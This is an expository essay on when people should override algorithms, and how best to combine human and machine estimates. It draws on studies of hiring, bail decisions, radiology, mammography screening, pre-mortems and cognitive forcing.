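With only two possible answers, as in the earlier example of the sceptic, overrides change the number of correct decisions by

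wrong predictions overruled − right predictions overruled

This is positive only if the formula was wrong in more than half of the cases in which someone overruled it.

Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 cases and a parole officer overrules it in 20. If the officer picked those 20 at random, the formula would be wrong in about 4 of them, and accuracy would fall from 80% to 68%. Now suppose the officer has some insight, so that the formula is wrong in 8 of the 20, twice its usual rate. Accuracy would still fall, but only to 76%. The overrides improve accuracy only if the formula is wrong in at least 11 of the 20.

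The better the formula, the fewer overrides can be worthwhile. If it is right in 95 cases of 100, someone who overrules it 10 times can't improve its accuracy even by catching all 5 of its mistakes, because the other 5 overrides replace right answers with wrong ones. When there are more than two possible answers, even catching a mistake may not help, since the person may replace one wrong answer with another. Overrides that don't improve accuracy can still be worthwhile if the mistakes they prevent do more harm than the ones they cause.

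An experiment published in 1986 suggests that knowledge can make people override a rule too often. Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen asked people which of two baseball players had won an award, and told them correctly that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Following the rule every time would have given 14 correct answers. Both groups averaged fewer than that, but people who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often.

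### Hiring managers

The field study *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined what happened when managers overrode a hiring formula at 15 companies. The companies were filling routine service jobs similar to call-centre work or data entry. They paid for several weeks of training, but half of these workers left within about 99 days. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked.

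Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it, after allowing for other differences. Hoffman and colleagues then looked for exceptions by managers, such as hiring an applicant rated yellow while one rated green went without a job. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner than the recruits of managers who made fewer, even at the same location. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more should have hired people who stayed longer.

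The researchers couldn't see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had said no would appear to have overruled the test. The study compares managers, not individual decisions, so some of the exceptions may have been good ones.

### Bail judges, and the few who beat the algorithm

American bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a city where the law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scores both risks from facts such as age and criminal record, then recommends release or detention.

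Some judges prefer to release more people, which is a difference in values, not skill, so the researchers compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

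The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and, for defendants who looked similar on paper, overruled the algorithm about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, none of which the algorithm used. The less successful judges put more on demographic facts such as race, and were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

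The better judges may have succeeded partly because they more often required addiction treatment or counselling as a condition of release, which may have prevented some misconduct, and not only because they predicted better. An AI system that can read case notes could also consider a defendant's addiction or debts, so even these judges would have fewer good reasons to override it.

Judges also consider how others will see their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One possible reason is that a judge can point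 to the recommendation if the defendant commits another crime.

### Algorithm aversion and its opposite

Dawes knew of a hospital that stopped using a formula for psychiatric diagnosis because it made obvious errors, although no clinician had ever diagnosed more accurately. Psychologists now call this algorithm aversion, which means preferring human judgement to an algorithm that is at least as accurate.

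Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper. In their experiments, people chose whether their pay would depend on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person, usually themselves. One task was to predict how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person.

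In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported an apparently opposite result. In one experiment, people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their guess. The advice was always the same, but on average people moved 45% of the way towards it when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst's participants were also much more willing to use the model if they hadn't seen it forecast. People's preference for an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm's advice with other people's, and found a weaker preference for the algorithm when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. The choice of alternative can't fully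 explain the difference between the results, because Dietvorst and colleagues also found aversion when the alternative was another participant's forecast.

Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann reported in 2019 that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. But Logg's participants preferred an algorithm's advice even when predicting romantic attraction.

People can also prefer an algorithm to other advisers and still rely on it too little. If the algorithm is much more accurate than they are, a weight of 0.45 is too low. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals gave algorithms less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

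In recent experiments with AI, Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of a chatbot's wrong answers, while the people judging used-car prices overruled more than a quarter of the correct advice they received. Seeing errors does not have to make people reject advice altogether, since the chatbot users who got money and feedback rejected more of the wrong answers but not more of the right ones.

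Distrusting a computer system can be as dangerous as trusting it blindly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Replies on behalf of judgement

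Defenders of judgement can reply that these comparisons often rest on incomplete evidence, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants have low risk scores. A judge releases 90, of whom 9 commit misconduct, and detains the other 10 because of something said in court. The algorithm would have released all 100. If the 10 were no riskier than the rest, the misconduct rate under the algorithm would be 10%, but if 6 of them would have offended, it would be 15%. A researcher who looked only at the released defendants could not distinguish these two cases, and would miss the judge's good work in the second.

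In the bail study, no one could observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Depending on what one assumes about them, anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by relying on the court's almost random assignment of cases to judges. Because different judges saw similar defendants, the researchers could estimate how one judge's detained defendants would have behaved from the results of judges who released nearly everyone with the same score. Several estimation methods gave similar results, so the finding is fairly convincing, but it is still partly an inference about people whom judges never released.

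A formula may also predict something other than what people want. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, describe one that predicts the auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines better than expert tasters do. It is a good guide for an investor but less useful to someone choosing a bottle to enjoy with dinner. Similarly, managers who overruled the hiring test might have been choosing better workers who would stay for less time. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of this in the companies that recorded output per hour, but those companies accounted for only about a quarter of the workers hired.

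When a formula leaves out an aim, people can often add it instead of overruling the formula case by case. In 1974, Denver's police wanted more powerful bullets and civil liberties groups objected. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered to them, then had ballistics experts rate each bullet on its stopping power and on the risks of serious injury and harm to bystanders. Weighting the three equally, they found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to injure them seriously. The city adopted it.

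The most practical objection is that conditions change. A formula fitted to past cases can suddenly become wrong, and people may hear about the change months before it shows up in the data. The city in the bail study updated its algorithm several times, and stopped using that version in early 2020 when the pandemic ended the defendant interviews it relied on. But a change like this usually affects many cases at once, so it is a better reason to suspend or refit the formula than to make individual exceptions. If courts start holding hearings by video, for example, all defendants may become less likely to miss them, which is little help to a judge deciding which ones to release.

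## How to combine a machine's estimate with a person's

When a person and a formula each give a number or probability, combining the two is often better than overruling the formula and discarding its answer. A person who is less accurate than a machine can still improve its estimate if they make different mistakes. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a machine together do better than either does alone.

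### The best weights for two estimates

Suppose a computer model and a surveyor each value a house. Neither is too high or too low on average, but the model's typical error is £6,000 and the surveyor's is £10,000 (both are standard deviations). A lender wants a single figure, and gives the model a weight of w:

combined estimate = w × model's estimate + (1 − w) × surveyor's estimate

Let m be the size of the machine's errors, h the size of the human's, and r the correlation between them. If r is 0, the model's error on a house gives no clue to the surveyor's. If r is 1, the two errors always rise and fall together. The average squared error of the combined estimate is

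w²m² + (1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w) × r·m·h

The last term is the cost of erring in the same direction. Plotted against w, the whole expression is a U-shaped curve, and setting its slope to zero gives the weight at the lowest point:

w = (h² − r·m·h) ÷ (m² + h² − 2r·m·h)

The table shows the results for this example.

| Correlation of errors | Model's best weight | Error with the best weights | Error with equal weights |
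|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | £5,100 | £5,800 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | £5,700 | £6,600 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | £6,000 | £7,200 |

When the errors are unrelated, combining the surveyor's valuation with the model's reduces the error from £6,000 to about £5,100, even though the surveyor is much less accurate, because the two errors sometimes cancel out. When the errors have a correlation of 0.6, adding the surveyor's valuation doesn't reduce the error. If the model is £6,000 too high, the surveyor will on average be £6,000 too high as well (0.6 × £10,000). The surveyor's valuation is then the model's with some unrelated error added, so the lender should ignore it.

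In general, the person's best weight falls to zero when r reaches m ÷ h. Such correlations are common, because people and machines often use the same evidence. The surveyor's and the model's estimates may both rely on recent sales nearby, and neither may account for the damp behind a wardrobe.

### Second opinions that are not independent

Now suppose the surveyor's errors were unrelated to the model's, but the surveyor sees the model's valuation and moves halfway towards it. The surveyor's typical error falls from £10,000 to about £5,800, but because half of the new valuation is the model's, the correlation between the surveyor's errors and the model's rises from 0 to about 0.5.

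A lender who treats the two valuations as independent will expect a combined error of about £4,200, but the actual error is still about £5,100, because the surveyor has learned nothing new about the house. The gap between the two valuations has also halved, so the lender is less likely to notice that a house is unusual.

If the lender knew that the surveyor always moved exactly halfway towards the model's figure, the lender could calculate the surveyor's original estimate. In practice, people move further in some cases than in others. A surveyor who adopts the model's figure whenever they feel unsure gives the lender no second opinion on those houses.

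### Estimating the weights

John Bates and Clive Granger published this method for pairs of forecasts in 1969. With the correct weights, the combined estimate is never less accurate on average than the better of the two. But people have to estimate the weights from past cases, and *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that correlations are especially hard to estimate. If a lender had records for 30 houses and found a correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.60. The surveyor's estimate would be very useful if the true correlation were at the low end of that range, but useless if it were at the high end.

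Bates and Granger suggested ignoring the correlation and weighting each forecast by its past accuracy, and later studies found that this usually works better than estimating the correlation. In the house example, assuming a correlation of 0 when it was 0.6 would raise the lender's error only from £6,000 to about £6,400.

Equal weights also do surprisingly well, as they did in Dawes's formulas. In the M4 forecasting competition, a simple average of several methods came third for yearly data. But equal weights are better suited to forecasters who are similarly accurate. In the house example, an equally weighted average beats the model alone only if the correlation is below about 0.07.

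### Four ways to share the work

If the surveyor and the model give their estimates separately, someone else can average them, using weights based on the past errors of each. Neither the surveyor nor the model has to detect its own mistakes. But if the weights are fixed, the surveyor's estimate counts no more than usual for a house where only the surveyor has noticed subsidence.

Averaging also helps little with yes-or-no answers. Suppose a machine is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person in 80, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in about 26 cases, and the machine will be right in 18 of these and the person in 8. Always siding with the machine gives the same 90 right answers as using it alone, whereas someone who always knew which to believe would get 98.

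*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a proof that a rule based only on the person's and the machine's overall accuracy generally can't achieve complementarity. Complementarity requires information about the particular case, such as how confident each of them is.

Most commonly, the person sees the machine's advice and then decides. To decide well, they need to know how likely they are to be wrong in this case, how likely the machine is to be wrong, and how much of their evidence the machine has already used. In the example, they would have to choose correctly in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements, or about 70%, to beat the machine alone. The harmful overrides by managers and judges show how difficult that is.

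Alternatively, the machine can decide most cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person, which researchers call deferral. For this to work, the machine's confidence must be lower on the cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose it makes 10 errors in 100 cases, and 8 of them are among the 20 cases where it is least confident. If a person gets 15 of those 20 right, total accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. If the cases are also hard for the person, who gets only 10 right, accuracy falls to 88%. In both examples, nobody reviews the other 2 errors, because the machine was more confident about those cases.

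Finally, the person and the machine can do different parts of the task. In Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, pathologists were good at rating the features of a tissue sample, and a formula was better at combining the ratings. Whoever designs the process has to know which parts each does well, but neither the person nor the machine has to detect its own mistakes in each case. The designer's task is often easier, because the designer can test each part separately before anyone relies on the result.

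### When people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in standard deviations, and a positive number means the combination did better.

| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
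| With people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| With the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI therefore helped people, but on average, using the more accurate of the two alone would have worked better. Where the law or safety requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is with people alone, and that result is encouraging.

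In one of the studies, people did three tasks with the help of an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI alone would have been better. But when they identified birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

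A simpler explanation doesn't require any such judgement. In the advice-taking experiments, people typically gave advice a weight of about 0.35. If the surveyor gave the model's valuations this weight, and their errors were unrelated, the combined estimate would have an error of about £6,800, better than the surveyor's £10,000 but worse than the model's £6,000. If the two error sizes were swapped, the same weight would reduce the surveyor's error from £6,000 to about £5,200. So giving advice this weight improves on the more accurate estimate if it is the person's, but does worse if it is the machine's.

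The finding for creating content, such as text or images, is less certain because it comes from only 34 of the 370 results and could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think AI may help with this work by doing the routine parts while people supply the ideas. Only 3 of the 106 experiments had assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. The average result of those three was positive (+0.22) but also uncertain.

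The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most tested older kinds of AI rather than assistants such as ChatGPT. They also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to study, and people in ordinary jobs may use AI differently. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss, which raised the possibility that the losses were disappearing.

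Newer evidence suggests they were not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. Excluding the most unusual experiments reduces that gap to 0.20.

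In this newer analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers warn that some other feature of those experiments could explain this, and they tested many features without correcting for the chance of a false positive. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

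### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on why people gain so little from accurate advice. The researchers asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. For some patients, the radiologists also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the X-ray. Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by comparing each assessment with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

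The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without it, the AI gave the higher probability to the one who had it 85% of the time. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own assessment would have raised this to 88%.

The radiologists did not achieve this gain. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

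Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when they put the probability of a condition near zero, but less accurate when they put it in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, about 0.26 on a scale where 1 is full weight, compared with 0.88 for their own. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

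Giving the AI's estimate too little weight can't explain the harm, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can send them in the wrong direction. For example, a radiologist might notice a faint shadow and decide it is probably harmless. The AI then gives a 40% probability of disease, which is higher than average, and the radiologist becomes more worried. But the AI is responding to the same shadow. If dangerous shadows of this kind usually get much higher probabilities, 40% should have been reassuring.

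The data fit this explanation. It predicts that the AI will help in about a quarter of the assessments, and the average error in those fell by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the rest, where it predicts harm or a mixed effect, the error rose by 0.03 to 0.04.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case. For airspace opacity, a cloudiness in the lungs, the AI alone did better than radiologists with AI when its prediction was confident, but radiologists did better than the AI when it was uncertain. If missing a diagnosis is serious enough, the best policy gives about half the cases to the AI alone. Radiologists read the rest, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. This would be more accurate than having radiologists read everything and save nearly half the cost of their time.

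That policy's results are calculated, and nobody has tried it on these patients. Radiologists who knew they were getting only the doubtful cases might read them differently. The experiment also gave participants just 50 examples of the AI's predictions to learn from, so months of use with feedback might have taught them to combine the evidence better.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A large Swedish trial divided the work differently and had a better result. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, they correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

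In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues compared two ways of reading mammograms. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. With AI, the software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, roughly one in ten. In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, using AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, from 83,231 to 46,345.

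The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists looked at each image first without the marks and then with them, although they already knew its risk score. They had instructions to call women in the top 1% of risk back for more tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists had to decide how far to adjust their own estimate for each prediction. In the Swedish trial, much of the AI's influence came through a rule that assigned a second reader to the riskiest images, so nobody had to judge how much weight the score deserved. A radiologist still had to interpret the AI's marks, and we can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from the marks, the scores or the extra attention to risky images.

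The trial did not test the AI alone, so it shows an improvement on normal practice but not complementarity. Another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, did test the AI alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a radiologist and an AI together detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone detected 2% fewer. Both differences could be due to chance. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the ScreenTrustCAD radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results, so their opinions were independent of it.

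According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), screening in Sweden found 76 more cancers with AI than without it (338 compared with 262). But only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group (82 compared with 93), and that difference could have been due to chance. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and later screening rounds should help to show which.

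### What people add as machines improve

If the computer model's typical error fell from £6,000 to £3,000 while the surveyor's stayed at £10,000, the surveyor's best weight would fall from 26% to 8%, even if their errors were unrelated. Adding the surveyor's estimate would reduce the model's error by only 4%, compared with 14% before. The surveyor's opinion would also become worthless at a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, instead of 0.6.

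People may also use their remaining knowledge badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who, like the radiologists, forget that they share evidence with the AI. If the overlap is small, even a weak AI's advice helps them. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes them worse and only a stronger one helps. If it is large, giving them advice is never the best option, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. In all three cases, a good enough AI does best alone unless people learn to use it better.

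Campagner and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call the dominance trap. In their analysis of seven medical case studies, a machine that was much better than its users could discourage them from correcting errors they would otherwise have caught. They also found that a person and a machine together could still do better than either alone, even when the person sometimes followed wrong advice, as long as the two made different mistakes.

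Experience may change how people use AI, though not necessarily for the better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Patients' death rate did not change, but it is too crude a measure to show which explanation is right.

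People can improve on a machine's estimate for longest where they have information it lacks. In the chest X-ray experiment this was the clinical history, but a newer AI that can read medical notes would have that too. A radiologist who then spent all day agreeing with the software would add very little, and would be more useful examining patients or concentrating on the images the software rates as uncertain.

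When people and machines are about equally accurate, as the professional forecasters and the best AI systems were in the summer of 2026, equal weights are best as long as the correlation between their errors is below 1. Averaging the two estimates would reduce the typical error by 29% if their errors were unrelated, but by only 5% if the correlation were 0.8.

An organisation can find out which situation it is in by testing the person, the machine and the combination on the same cases, and repeating the test whenever the machine changes. Many of the experiments in *AutoAnalysis* did not test the machine alone, so their results cannot show whether the person improved the machine's decisions or made them worse.

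## Methods for using advice without surrendering judgement

A hospital can test its doctors and a machine on hundreds of past cases, but a patient making a single decision needs a procedure to follow. Mansharamani proposes six principles for such people and supports them mainly with stories. Researchers have tested some similar ideas, as well as ways of presenting a machine's advice so that people think before accepting it.

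### Asking several advisers

In his summary for the Next Big Idea Club, Mansharamani retells the parable of the blind men and the elephant, in which the man who feels a leg thinks he has found a tree and the man who feels the trunk thinks it is a snake. He advises people to consult several experts when the stakes are high and to welcome disagreement between them. This works best if the client gives each adviser the same facts and collects all the answers before sharing any of them, because an adviser who has seen another's answer may repeat its errors.

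In 2019, Michael Barnett and colleagues analysed practice cases that doctors and medical trainees had diagnosed online. Individuals were right 62.5% of the time. When the researchers pooled the diagnoses of nine people who had worked separately, accuracy rose to 85.6%. However, the researchers used a fixed rule to combine the answers, while a patient with two conflicting opinions has to choose between them.

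Second opinions often differ from the first. In a 2017 study of 286 patients referred to the Mayo Clinic by their primary care clinicians, the final diagnosis clearly differed from the original in 21% of cases, confirmed it in 12% and made it more precise in the rest. These patients' problems were hard enough to need a referral, and the researchers treated the Mayo Clinic's diagnosis as correct, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary diagnosis is wrong.

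### Asking questions and supplying context

In an essay for the Social Impact Review, Mansharamani tells readers to play devil's advocate with their advisers. Playing this role may be less useful than finding someone who really disagrees. In a 2001 experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups had more original thoughts when one member sincerely held a minority view than when a member had been told to argue for it.

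Simple questions also help. In 2011, Heather Shepherd and colleagues sent actors posing as patients to family doctors in Australia. In some visits the actors asked what their options were, what benefits and harms each had, and how likely those were. The doctors gave better information in those visits.

There is good evidence that advisers overlook people's circumstances. In a 2010 study by Saul Weiner and colleagues, actors posing as patients made 399 visits to 111 American doctors. The doctors planned appropriate care 73% of the time in straightforward cases, but only 22% of the time when the right plan depended on something in the patient's life, such as being unable to afford a drug, even though the actors dropped hints. Patients would therefore be wise to state such facts plainly, though the study didn't test whether this is enough.

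### Imagining that the plan has failed

Mansharamani's third principle is to hold a pre-mortem, a technique Gary Klein popularized. Team members assume their plan has already failed badly. Each spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, then the team compares lists and changes the plan.

Collins, in *The premortem*, quotes the common claim about premortems that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The claim goes back to experiments published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which measured how many reasons people gave for an event and what kind, but not whether the reasons were correct. Someone who lists 13 possible causes of failure instead of 10 may still miss the one that matters. The experiments also suggested that people gave more reasons because they were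 treating the event as certain, not because they were looking back on it.

In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu, using one of five methods. Collins reports that the pre-mortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. Reducing confidence is useful if people are overconfident, but nobody carried out the plan, so the study can't show whether the students' new confidence was more accurate or their revised plans were better.

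Field exercises provide more direct evidence. *Improving Planning*, a 2017 master's thesis, describes 52 US Army cadets who worked in teams on six timed exercises, using a pre-mortem in half the exercises and a standard military method in the other half. *Premortem light* reports that teams using a short version of the pre-mortem produced better plans and made fewer errors than with their usual method, without taking longer overall. The two may describe the same exercises, and if so they are one piece of evidence.

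People who use pre-mortems at work tend to like them. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US nuclear sites, reviewed 39 pre-mortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and judged the method very good at finding risks. But the reviewers were assessing a practice their own site had adopted, and finding many risks does not by itself make a project succeed.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used the method in government, warn that the results may leak and weaken support for a policy. Some participants may also use it to water a plan down or delay it in a futile attempt to remove all risk. Miller and Rosenblum therefore used the method quietly in a trusted group and kept no written record, which makes it difficult to check later whether the warnings it produced were right.

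### Looking elsewhere and listening to outsiders

Mansharamani wants people to ask experts why they are concentrating on one part of a problem. A client could also ask what the expert has not looked at and who normally would.

Experts searching for one thing can miss another. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of a typical growth, into one of the scans, and 20 of the radiologists didn't notice it. A second look with a different question in mind might have helped, but the experiment didn't test this. It wouldn't make sense for radiologists to search less carefully for cancer in order to notice unexpected objects.

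Mansharamani bases his advice to "embrace fresh eyes" on the story of Franck Goddio, a financial consultant who discovered the sunken city of Thonis-Heracleion off the coast of Egypt in 2000, after looking in places that experienced archaeologists had dismissed. Mansharamani suggests that experience had given the archaeologists blind spots.

One success chosen after the event is almost no evidence of how often outsiders are right. Suppose 1 in 100 searches by professionals succeeds, but only 1 in 1,000 by outsiders. If outsiders make 5,000 searches, about five will succeed, and each will make a good story. Goddio was also less of an outsider than the story implies. He had founded an institute for underwater archaeology in 1987 and had already excavated several shipwrecks.

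A 2010 study by Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani is much better evidence because it includes the failures. They examined 166 scientific problems that companies had posted online with prizes for solutions. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and those whose field was further from the problem were more likely to submit a winning solution. The companies could test each solution, so bad ideas did little harm. A patient can't try 50 treatments suggested by strangers, so outsiders' ideas are most useful when someone can check them easily and safely before acting on them.

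### Keeping hold of the goal

Mansharamani compares a person who uses experts to the conductor of an orchestra, who can't play every instrument but has to bring the players together. People can apply this by writing down what they want, and what they would give up for it, before they hear a recommendation. Otherwise they may adopt the adviser's goal without noticing. For example, investors who ask how to pay less tax might forget that they were planning to sell.

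The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have tested leaflets, videos and websites that explain the options and help patients work out what matters to them. In a 2024 Cochrane review of 209 trials, patients who used these materials scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale and more often made choices that matched their own values. This supports combining expert advice with one's own judgement, but only in a limited form, because the patients decided which outcomes mattered and relied on experts for the probabilities.

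### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing adds a step to a procedure or interface to make people think before they accept advice. The simplest version makes them record their own answer first.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three kinds of forcing in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient.

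| | Without AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing more than tripled the number of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with forcing still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, because people with forcing seem to have used good advice less. If the figures in the last row are right, forcing would reduce accuracy whenever the AI was wrong in fewer than about one case in five. That estimate is rough, but it suggests reserving forcing for decisions where accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

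The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses software by asking its staff what they prefer may therefore choose the version that protects them least. A 30-second wait per scan would also add 50 minutes to the day of a radiologist who reads 100 scans.

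Other evidence supports answering before seeing advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which laypeople and doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. But people who commit to an answer may defend it, as participants in the advice-taking experiments did. The first answer is most useful if someone keeps it as a separate piece of evidence and combines it with the machine's answer using a rule.

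Forcing questions may work less well on longer tasks. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Before giving their verdict, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan, another had to say what would happen if one of its steps changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

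People who examined assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the "what if" question, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. Participants still rated the "what if" question as more helpful.

A further analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the main result. In it, people who examined assumptions had less than half the odds of judging a draft correctly, compared with people who got no questions. But this analysis also found that people judged faulty drafts more accurately than sound ones, while the raw figures show the opposite. The researchers may have accidentally swapped the codes for correct and incorrect judgements, in which case examining assumptions did help. Until they clear this up, the experiment is weak support for Mansharamani's advice to question assumptions.

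### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

People often ask an adviser to explain a recommendation, assuming that a bad explanation will expose a bad answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this assumption with an AI about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 people, many of whom they later screened out, to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school entrance test.

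On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone (complementarity). When the AI also explained its answer by highlighting the words that supported it, accuracy was 88%. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

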